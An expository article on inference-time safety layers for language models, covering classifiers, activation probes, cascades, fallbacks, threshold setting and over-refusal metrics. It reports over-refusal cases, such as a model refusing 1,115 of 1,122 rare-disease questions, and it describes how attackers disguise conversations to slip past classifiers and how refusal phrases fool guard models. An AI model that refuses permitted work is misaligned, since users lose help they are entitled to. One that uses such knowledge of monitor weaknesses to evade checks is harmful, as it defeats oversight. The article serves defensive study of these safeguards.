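# Inference-time safety overrides in language models and their effect on over-refusal

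## What a safety override is and how its errors are counted

A safety override occurs when software running alongside a language model replaces the model's own answer during use. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants run this software, called the safety layer. It scores each exchange for risk, and when the score is high it blocks the answer, changes it or passes the request to a different model. The layer mistakenly lets some dangerous requests through and stops some harmless ones. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal.

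A modern chat model refuses some requests even without a separate safety system. For example, it will explain how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth but decline to give a recipe for a nerve agent. Its developers trained it on examples of good replies and rewarded the kinds of reply they wanted, which adjusted the numbers inside the model until it answered the first sort of question and refused the second. It does this without checking a list of forbidden topics. The model's learned policy is the behaviour this training produces, including when it answers and when it refuses on its own.

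Training alone determines which requests a bare model refuses, and it can make the model refuse harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% on such requests, but also from 2% to 74% on harmless questions that merely sound alarming, most of which had nothing to do with politics. In a related experiment, adding pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless requests to the training data partly fixed the problem. On unseen pairs, refusals of the harmless request fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful one fell from 92% to 88%. But each such correction requires another round of training, which may unintentionally change other answers.

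### The override rule

An override leaves the model's weights alone and works on what goes in and what comes out. Write *x* for the request, *y* for the model's answer, *r* for the risk score of the exchange and *t* for the threshold. The rule is then:

- if *r* < *t*, the user receives *y*;
- if *r* ≥ *t*, the layer carries out some other action, and the user receives the result of that.

The score usually comes from a classifier, often a separate model trained for the job, called a guard model. Some layers score the request before the language model has produced anything, in which case there is no answer for the override to replace.

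The layer commonly takes one of three actions. It can send a fixed response written in advance. It can rewrite the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. It can also use a fallback, which means passing the request to another model, usually a less capable one.

One service can use more than one safety override. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every user request to the Fable models. Most flagged requests can go to an older, less capable Opus model, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

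One variant of the rule can remove a refusal as well as add one. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write its answer first, checks whether that answer is a refusal, and separately scores the request. If the score is above the upper of two thresholds and the model has answered, *RISA* replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If the score is below the lower threshold and the model has refused, the model has to try again. Otherwise the first answer stands.

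They look at the first answer because intervening without checking it can spoil a good one. In one of their test cases, a model had correctly explained how to blow up a balloon, and a method that adjusts the model's internal activations as it runs turned the explanation into a refusal. In another, the same kind of intervention turned a proper refusal to help rob a casino into a step-by-step plan.

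### What does not count as an override

Further training differs from a safety override because it changes the learned policy itself. Switching off a safety layer restores the old behaviour at once, but a retrained model has no such switch. A system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation) is harder to classify because it acts while the model is in use and can make the model much more cautious. But the model still writes whatever the user reads, so the resulting refusals count as the learned policy's.

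A refusal that the model writes itself isn't an override either, though the two can look identical on a screen. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, reports that across all the models it covers, 70% of the rationales for not complying were ethical and 23% of the refusals were bare, with no reason given. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 92% were bare. In a further 2% of cases, a safety filter had blocked the request, which the paper calls a maximally bare refusal, "not even realized in the model's voice". So readers can't tell from the wording of a curt refusal whether it came from the model or the filter.

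Developers have better evidence than users about what caused a refusal, because the response carries labels. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* says that a response has the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier intervenes, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. An earlier guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), said that both kinds carried that stop reason and that a further field identified the classifier. Anyone who counts refusals by their labels has to know which convention applied, or they may miss the model's own refusals.

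### Shielding, and what got lost on the way

The idea of correcting a trained system from outside appeared earlier in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built a checker called a shield, which passes on the agent's chosen action if it is safe and substitutes a safe one if it isn't. In their example, the agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and is meant to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. As much as two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield won't let the valve open above 93 litres, even though enough water might drain in time to prevent an overflow. The shield works on an agent that has finished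 learning, and the agent needs no information about it. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, if the description of how the tank can behave is correct, the system never breaks the safety rule, and the shield blocks an action only when some possible course of events would break it.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) compares safety mechanisms in robots and language models. A robot's safety mechanism may modify a proposed action, override it, or hand control to a simpler backup controller whose safety is well understood. Rewrites, fixed responses and fallbacks play similar roles in language models, but without the proofs of safety. Engineers can measure the level in a tank and specify a limit, but nobody has a formula for harmful text, so a safety layer has to estimate harm with a classifier that is sometimes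 wrong. Nor has anyone verified the fallback model the way engineers verify a backup controller. The paper describes the assurances that existing guardrails offer as primarily empirical, which in practice means that evaluating them requires counting their errors.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical service receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless. Its safety layer uses fixed responses and a fallback model, but no rewrites.

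| What happens to the request | Harmful (100) | Harmless (900) |
|---|---|---|
| No override; the model answers | 3 | 843 |
| No override; the model writes a refusal | 7 | 12 |
| Override: fixed response | 70 | 15 |
| Override: fallback model | 20 | 30 |

Suppose also that the fallback model refuses the 20 harmful requests and answers the 30 harmless ones. Five measures follow.

**Recall** is the share of harmful requests that the layer catches: 70 + 20 out of 100, or 90%.

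**The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that it flags: 15 + 30 out of 900, or 5%.

**Precision** is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. The layer flagged 135 and was right about 90, so precision is 67%.

The **pass rate** is the share of all requests that the chosen model handles without an override. Here it is 865 out of 1,000, or 86.5%. A request still counts as passed if the model itself writes a refusal.

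**Over-refusal** is the share of harmless requests that are refused, whether by the model or by the layer. The model refused 12 of the 900 harmless requests and the layer refused another 15, so over-refusal was 27 out of 900, or 3%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single column of the table, so they don't depend on how common harmful requests are, but precision depends on it strongly. If one request in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in ten, the same layer at the same threshold catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests in a set of 100,000 and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is then below 2%. A classifier that does well on a balanced test can therefore be wrong about nearly every request it flags when harmful requests are rare.

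Recall also understates how much protection the whole system gives, because it measures only the layer. The layer missed ten harmful requests, but the model refused seven of those by itself, so only three got an answer. Chang and colleagues use the correct refusal rate, which is based only on the final response to each harmful request and so measures the layer, the model and the fallback together. Here it would be 97%.

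The same split appears among the harmless requests, where it matters more. The 30 that went to the fallback model are false positives because the layer wrongly flagged them, but they aren't refusals, because the users got answers. If those 30 users got a fixed response instead, over-refusal would more than double, from 3% to 6.3%, even though the classifier and its 5% false-positive rate stayed the same.

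In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 switches to another model by default, but developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic warns them in *Refusals and fallback* that benign work in biology and cybersecurity can trigger the classifiers. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested the model through the API on 1,122 questions from RareBench, a test on rare diseases. No fallback ran, and 1,115 of the questions returned refusals. With a working fallback, a weaker model could have answered the flagged questions. An over-refusal count would then have missed most of the problem, but the pass rate would have shown it with or without a fallback.

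Over-refusal can also rise without a rise in the false-positive rate. The 12 harmless requests that the model itself refused count toward over-refusal but not toward the false-positive rate. López-Ávila's retrained model, with its 74% over-refusal rate, had no safety layer and therefore no false positives to count. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity tasks, handles this sensibly by recording the model's refusals and the provider's blocks separately, dividing both by the same number of attempts, and adding the results.

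### Test sets for over-refusal

Real requests don't come labelled as harmless or harmful, so researchers write test sets whose labels they know. The usual example is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Each prompt is a single English question that shares vocabulary with dangerous ones. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another uses figures of speech, and others ask about violence in video games, historical events, definitions of alarming words or the private details of fictional characters.

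The team also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". They included the unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones, but did not intend them as a full test of safety.

Scoring refusals takes judgement. Röttger and colleagues read the responses themselves and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model objects but then helps anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%.

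Later work mostly uses a classifier to sort the responses, and the classifier makes errors too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one popular classifier, WildGuard, with human readers on responses to all 450 XSTest prompts, and the two agreed on 89.5%. Responses that asked for clarification or corrected the premise of the question were among the difficult cases. A gap of a few points between two systems on XSTest could easily come from the classifier's errors.

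The same prompts can test a guard model directly, without a chat model, which gives a false-positive rate. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for its guard model, or ten of the 250 safe prompts. Precision on XSTest is a poor guide to precision elsewhere, since 44% of its prompts are unsafe, a far higher share than an ordinary service is likely to see. The over-refusal rate doesn't transfer to ordinary use either, because every safe prompt was included for looking dangerous, unlike most real questions.

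Newer test sets cover a wider range of prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers 580 single prompts, each with the words likely to trigger a refusal marked, and a companion set of longer conversations. Results on one set may not predict results on another well. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated new borderline questions and found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between models' scores on them and their scores on XSTest. It attributes this to XSTest measuring a different aspect of over-refusal, which seems right because XSTest is built mainly around misleading words.

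## How the safety layer scores an exchange

The risk a classifier can detect when scoring an exchange depends on whether it reads the request alone, the answer alone, or the request together with the answer as the model writes it.

### Request, answer or exchange

A request classifier can finish before the model writes anything, so the user never receives part of a harmful answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Google's Gemini models that is designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But its only input is the user's text, and harmless questions about security can look a lot like harmful ones. One of the paper's harmless test prompts is a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw to break into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A request classifier's score also doesn't show whether the model would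 have refused anyway or given an acceptable answer.

An answer classifier scores what the model writes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, combined one with a separate request classifier to protect Anthropic's Claude models. Waiting for the complete answer would have delayed every reply, so their answer classifier updates its score after each token (a word or piece of a word), estimating whether the whole answer will be harmful. When the score passes the threshold, the layer stops the answer, but the user has already received everything before that point.

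Both classifiers learned from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry and the restricted side includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category, and the team added ordinary harmless text. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal, which makes sense because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were dangerous would probably block harmless chemistry too.

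An answer can look harmless when read without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could disguise a conversation so that neither half looked dangerous by itself. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then the answer in batches of tokens, taking the request into account each time. This needed no special training because they reused their request classifier.

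Anthropic paid outside testers to attack both designs with eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer. The testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Because two is a very small count and the systems guarded different Claude models, the real improvement could be larger or smaller. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computing power because a larger model had to read the answers.

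### A probe on the model's activations

Running a second language model over all traffic is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues turned to numbers that the first model produces anyway. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token at position *i*:

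- *z*ᵢ = *W* · *a*ᵢ + *b*
- *p*ᵢ = σ(*z*ᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ᵢ))

Here *a*ᵢ holds the activations from all layers, and *W* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns. The sum *z*ᵢ is called a logit, and the function σ turns it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, 4 means 98% and −4 means 2%. The activations at one token also carry information about the text before it, so the probe scores the exchange so far rather than a single word.

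The probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Anthropic had earlier reported on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

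Scoring every token can cause the layer to block harmless answers. The layer stops an answer the first time the score passes the threshold, so a 1,000-token answer gives the probe 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Even if only one in every 100,000 tokens raised one, the layer would block about 1% of harmless answers of that length. The layer can't use the rest of the answer to correct a false alarm, because it has already stopped the answer.

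Cunningham and colleagues deal with this partly by averaging. During training, they replace each logit with the mean of the last 16:

- *m*ᵢ = (*z*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ₋₁ + … + *z*ᵢ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has +8. The +8 token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the mean of all sixteen logits is −3.25, a probability of about 4%, so the answer continues. Harmful text tends to produce high logits over many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the mean. It blends each new logit into a running value, so only one number has to be stored.

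Averaging scores over too much text makes a probe miss harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that were mostly more than 900,000 tokens long, some of which contained a harmful request. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks. One that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The probe they chose takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

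### Training the probe to leave harmless text alone

Cunningham and colleagues also change how the probe is trained. Each of their example exchanges has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. When two exchanges begin the same way and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would pull the score for the shared opening up in one case and down in the other. The probe would end up giving the harmless opening a 50% probability of harm.

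So they weight the error at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates the text there:

- *L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · ℓ(*h*, σ(*m*ᵢ))
- *w*ᵢ = exp(*m*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*m*ⱼ / τ)

The label *h* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, an error that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring tokens, and the team set it to 1. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the total *L*.

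The weight is close to zero where the probe gives a strongly negative logit. The probe can therefore rate an innocent opening as innocent while adding almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange turns harmful later. In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If 99 of 100 positions have an average logit of −4 and the other has +2, that one position receives about 80% of the total weight, compared with 1% under equal weighting. Training then concentrates on lowering the one spike that would have stopped the answer.

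Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked earlier systems, with all classifiers set to flag the same share of ordinary conversations. The probe let the most attacks through when it used neither averaging nor weighting, and the fewest, about 1.4%, when it used both. That beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which the team had built from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

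Labelling smaller pieces of text avoids some of the difficulty. Alfano, Stein and colleagues did this for Reflection AI's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They used a language model to split long agent sessions, in which a model uses tools and runs commands, into chunks such as one request or one action, and to label each chunk separately. They then trained matching probes on the chunk labels and on one label per session. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the chunk-label probes scored about 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, and the session-label probes about 0.64. The session-label probes did slightly better at telling whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947.

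The timing of a flag within a session matters for over-refusal. If a model responds to a harmful request by refusing or by offering safe help, the score should drop again so that the user can read the reply. A probe that has learned only to detect harm somewhere in the session may keep flagging. Alfano and colleagues' finished probe still often mistimes its first flag. It first flagged the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful sessions, an earlier chunk in 279 and a later one in 795. It never flagged the other 168.

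### The second stage

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ doesn't refuse anything by itself. One reason for caution is that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The full system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the probe's score stays below a first threshold, nothing happens and the answer continues.
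3. If it passes that threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
4. The system combines the two logits, *z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier, and compares the result with the threshold for refusal.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3, meaning a 95% chance of harm, and the classifier gives it −5. The final logit is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, or about a 35% chance of harm, so a strongly negative classifier logit can outweigh a high probe logit. A classifier logit of −2 would offset less of the probe's score, giving a final logit of 0.75, or about 68%.

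A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't bother the user. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, compares escalation to passing a request up to a manager. In one month of traffic, the probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged about 50 of them, or 0.05% of all queries. If every escalation had led to a refusal, the refusal rate would have been roughly a hundred times higher.

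Keeping the probe's logit in the final score helps because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On the attack data, their rankings of exchanges agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The team chose the weights for this experiment on the test data, which probably overstates the benefit somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

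In any such cascade, the second classifier only checks the exchanges that the probe escalates. However accurate it is, it can't catch anything the probe misses, so the probe's threshold for escalation has to be low.

Other cascades choose the hard cases differently. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe has two thresholds. It clears requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one without further checks, and passes the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate router to recognise requests that a small guard model is likely to get wrong, and sends only those to a large one.

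### What the four systems cost and refused

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
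| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier used and an eighth of what the first cascade used. Part of the first cascade's saving came from newer models and better engineering rather than from its two stages.

The evidence on security is more limited. The last system's rate is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. The team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades. None of the paid testers got the first cascade to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

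The final system refused 0.050% of production queries, compared with 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. Anthropic accepted roughly 14 extra refusals per 100,000 queries in return for a system that needed much less compute and also seemed harder to break.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the new system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how often it would refuse. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper and reports an 87% drop. That comparison overstates the new design's advantage, because the 0.38% was the increase in refusals after adding the original classifiers to Claude.ai, and a rebuilt version of the same design refused only 0.073%. Compared with the rebuilt version, the drop is about a third. Most of the improvement since 2025 must have come from something other than the exchange classifier, the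 cascade and the probe.

### What a flag rate leaves out

A flag rate counts both correct and mistaken flags. If 50 of 100,000 exchanges are flagged, the rate is 0.05% whether 40 of those flags stopped someone seeking help with a weapon or only five did, but precision is 80% in the first case and 10% in the second. Anthropic's plain-language account describes the figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. To separate correct flags from mistaken ones, people or a more careful classifier would have to review a sample of the flagged exchanges.

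If nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate implies that the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. But that is an average over all users. Chemists and virologists, whose ordinary questions come much closer to the restricted topics, could have their questions flagged far more often.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier's score has no natural cut-off. A logit of 0 nominally means a 50% chance that the text is harmful, but the training data usually contains far more harmful text than a real service receives, so the actual chance in use is usually lower. Developers therefore choose the threshold by running the classifier on ordinary traffic and seeing how much it flags.

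Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and aimed to flag 0.1% of conversations. With 100,000 conversations, one would record the highest score in each, sort these scores from highest to lowest, and put the threshold just below the 100th. This method requires no harmful examples. Recall is the share of attacks the classifier flags at that threshold, and researchers can fairly compare two classifiers' recall once both flag the same share of ordinary conversations.

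The refusal rate on WildChat is only a rough guide to the rate elsewhere. The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, but one system refused 0.073% of production traffic and the other 0.038%.

Alfano and colleagues found much larger differences. They set separate thresholds for requests and for the model's work, because harmless examples of the two score in different ranges. They then moved both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a set held back for this purpose. They counted whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt hours of legitimate work. With the thresholds fixed, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test, close to the target. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, but about 19% of the harmless sessions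 supplied by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The Gray Swan figure has a wide margin of error, but the probe also flagged 6.9% of the harmless deployment sessions in the main test, about 12 times the rate for the coding sessions.

A stricter limit on false positives also lowers recall. When Alfano and colleagues allowed the probe to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, the share of harmful chunks it caught fell from 93.1% to 65.0%.

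Kramár and colleagues weight each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total, rather than fixing a flag rate in advance. A missed attack has a weight of 5, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has 50, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question has 2. The weight for ordinary traffic is high because attacks are rare. Because the weight for harmless cybersecurity questions is low, people who work in security get more of the false alarms. In the tests, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of short everyday coding prompts and 6.7% of short harmless cybersecurity questions, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks.

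### Refusal phrases mistaken for safety

Changing a classifier's threshold will not fix it if it has learned to rely on the wrong feature. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that openly available guard models that read answers tend to score an answer as safer when it contains the wording of a refusal, even when the rest of the answer is harmful.

Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers from a standard test set and checked whether adding any of three refusal phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. Across seven guard models, the verdict changed for 16.4% of the answers on average. WildGuard, the response-sorting classifier from the over-refusal tests, was the most susceptible, at 37.7%. Neutral sentences changed its verdict in only 0.7% of cases, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result. Smaller guard models were generally more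 susceptible than larger ones from the same family.

The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A model trained on it can do well by recognising the typical wording of a refusal and ignoring the rest of the response. Two guard models trained on more varied safe answers, including explanations of risks and offers of other help, changed their verdicts about 5% of the time, only slightly more often than for neutral sentences.

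A guard model has to recognise refusals, or it may override replies in which the language model has already declined. Feng and colleagues cut the average error rate from 16.4% to 3.4% by switching off a small set of internal components linked to the error, without retraining the models. The five guard models that also label refusals still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%.

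## Why the riskiest requests get a fixed response

To choose the safety layer's response, a developer has to consider both the probability of harm given by the risk score and how bad each possible mistake would be. A 5% chance of harm might justify blocking a question about nerve agents but not one about picking locks, because answering the first by mistake could do far more damage.

### Comparing the expected costs

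Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful. Four costs matter, all in the same arbitrary unit:

- *M* is the harm done by answering a harmful request.
- *R* is the harm left after a softer action, meaning a rewrite or a fallback.
- *S* is what the softer action costs a harmless user.
- *B* is what a block costs a harmless user.

Assume that answering a harmless request costs nothing and that blocking a harmful one leaves no harm. The expected costs are then:

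- answer: *pM*
- soften: *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*

Softening costs less than answering when *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* < *pM*. Solving for *p* gives the first threshold:

- *p* > *S* / (*S* + *M* − *R*)

Blocking costs less than softening when (1 − *p*)*B* < *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*, which gives the second:

- *p* > (*B* − *S*) / (*B* − *S* + *R*)

Suppose *M* = 1,000, *R* = 50, *S* = 1 and *B* = 10. The first threshold is 1/951, or about 0.1%, and the second is 9/59, or about 15%. The layer should answer below 0.1%, soften between the two and block above 15%. Four example requests show the costs on either side of each threshold:

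| Probability of harm | Answer | Soften | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 1.02 | 10.00 | Answer |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 9.95 | Soften |
| 5% | 50.00 | 3.45 | 9.50 | Soften |
| 40% | 400.00 | 20.60 | 6.00 | Block |

Most requests that the layer blocks near the second threshold are harmless. Of 100 requests with a 15% chance of harm, 85 come from people who deserve an answer. Blocking all 100 causes those people a loss of 850 units. Softening the responses instead causes 85 units of inconvenience and leaves 750 units of harm, a total of 835, which is nearly as much.

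If blocking is the only alternative to answering, it is the better choice when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*), or about 1%. Adding a softer action lowers the threshold for intervening from 1% to 0.1%, so the layer flags more harmless requests and the pass rate falls. For example, a request with a 0.5% chance of harm would have gone straight to the model before, but now gets the softer action. The threshold for blocking rises from 1% to 15%, so requests between those two levels get some kind of answer instead of a refusal.

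The less harm an action does, the more often a layer should use it. If a better fallback model halved *S*, softening would start at about 0.05%. A developer who sets thresholds this way may therefore see the pass rate drop after improving the fallback, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

Rearranging the two thresholds shows that a softer action is worth having only when *S*/*B* is smaller than 1 − *R*/*M*. That is, its burden on harmless users, as a fraction of the burden of a block, must be smaller than the fraction of the harm it prevents. Here the softer action is a tenth as burdensome as a block and prevents 95% of the harm, so it easily meets the condition.

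### Severe harm and uncertain costs

The second threshold, between softening and blocking, depends on *R*, the harm that remains after the softer action, and doesn't contain *M*, the harm of a full answer. In practice, *R* usually grows with *M*. If the harm were ten times worse and the softer action still let a twentieth of it through, *M* would be 10,000 and *R* would be 500, and blocking would start at 1.8% instead of 15%. This is the main reason to send a fixed response on the most dangerous subjects at scores that would only trigger a fallback on other subjects.

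One threshold for every subject is a poor fit. *PGuard* (2026), a guard model for text and images, has a separate threshold for each category of risk. In one version that checks text answers, the thresholds range from 10% to 99%. They can't be used to rank the categories by severity, because calibration also corrects for a guard model's tendency to score some categories higher than others.

Some systems can take more than two actions. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends four steps for a conversation whose accumulated risk passes a threshold. The guardrail first warns the user and asks what they intend, then adds friction such as an extra confirmation, then switches to a more cautious model or system prompt, and ends the session if the risk persists. Each step inconveniences a harmless user more than the one before.

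For AI agents, the softer action can be asking the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. It criticises guards that can only label actions safe or unsafe, because they send every uncertain case to the user, who learns to approve alerts without reading them. Asking seems like a small burden, but it then prevents hardly any harm, so *R* in the calculation rises towards *M*.

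The hardest part is quantifying the harms. Nobody knows the value of *M* for help with a weapon to within a factor of ten, and if blocking is the only action, a tenfold error moves the threshold from 1% to 0.1% or 9%. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, avoid needing *M* by setting a tolerable level of risk instead. They estimate the risk of each candidate setting and add a margin that covers the worst underestimate across all the candidates. A setting is eligible only if the total is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% and a margin of 0.3 points, a setting with an estimated risk of 0.6% would pass and one at 0.8% would fail.

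The method assumes that a policy known to be safe is available as a last resort. For a chatbot, a fixed response is the obvious candidate, since the developers know its exact wording in advance. But someone still has to choose the tolerance, and the guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows large.

### A model can register harm and still answer

A large language model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones may still fail to refuse the harmful ones. This is a reason to take the decision away from it, even though it usually understands a request better than a small classifier does.

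*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested refusals in 23 languages on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1). The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, compared with 43.9% in six that are rare there, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. They also refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the rare languages.

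To check whether the models had failed to understand the requests, Aziz and colleagues recorded the activations for harmful and harmless requests in the ten common languages, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction in activation space from harmless towards harmful. Removing this direction while the models ran cut refusals of harmful requests to almost nothing in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two, so the models' refusals depended on it.

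Then they scored requests in the other languages by how far their activations lay along the same direction. The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests well, with most languages above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. This included some languages where the models refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. Harmful requests in rare languages did score lower overall, often too low for the learned policy to produce a refusal, even though the scores still distinguished them from harmless ones.

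Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research with a similar pattern, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

As a fix, Aziz and colleagues added a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and they set its threshold separately for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier judged a request harmful, the system strengthened the harmful direction in the activations. Otherwise, the system removed that direction. Refusals of harmful requests in the six rare languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. A classifier without examples from the target language worked for Qwen and Gemma but left Llama worse than before, so a threshold set on English and other common languages doesn't always work for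 rare ones.

This is an adjustment inside the model rather than an override, because the model still writes the reply. It can therefore fail to refuse a request even when the classifier correctly labels it as harmful. The classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful requests that Qwen didn't refuse, compared with about half for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma. If the same classifier had triggered a fixed response, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests would have been about 88% instead of 63%. Over-refusal might well have risen too, because harmless requests that the classifier mislabelled would also have received the fixed response.

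The study covers only small open models, and its automated judge tended to overcount refusals. Larger models may have a narrower gap between what they detect and how they respond, but a developer can't assume the gap is zero.

### Text written in advance

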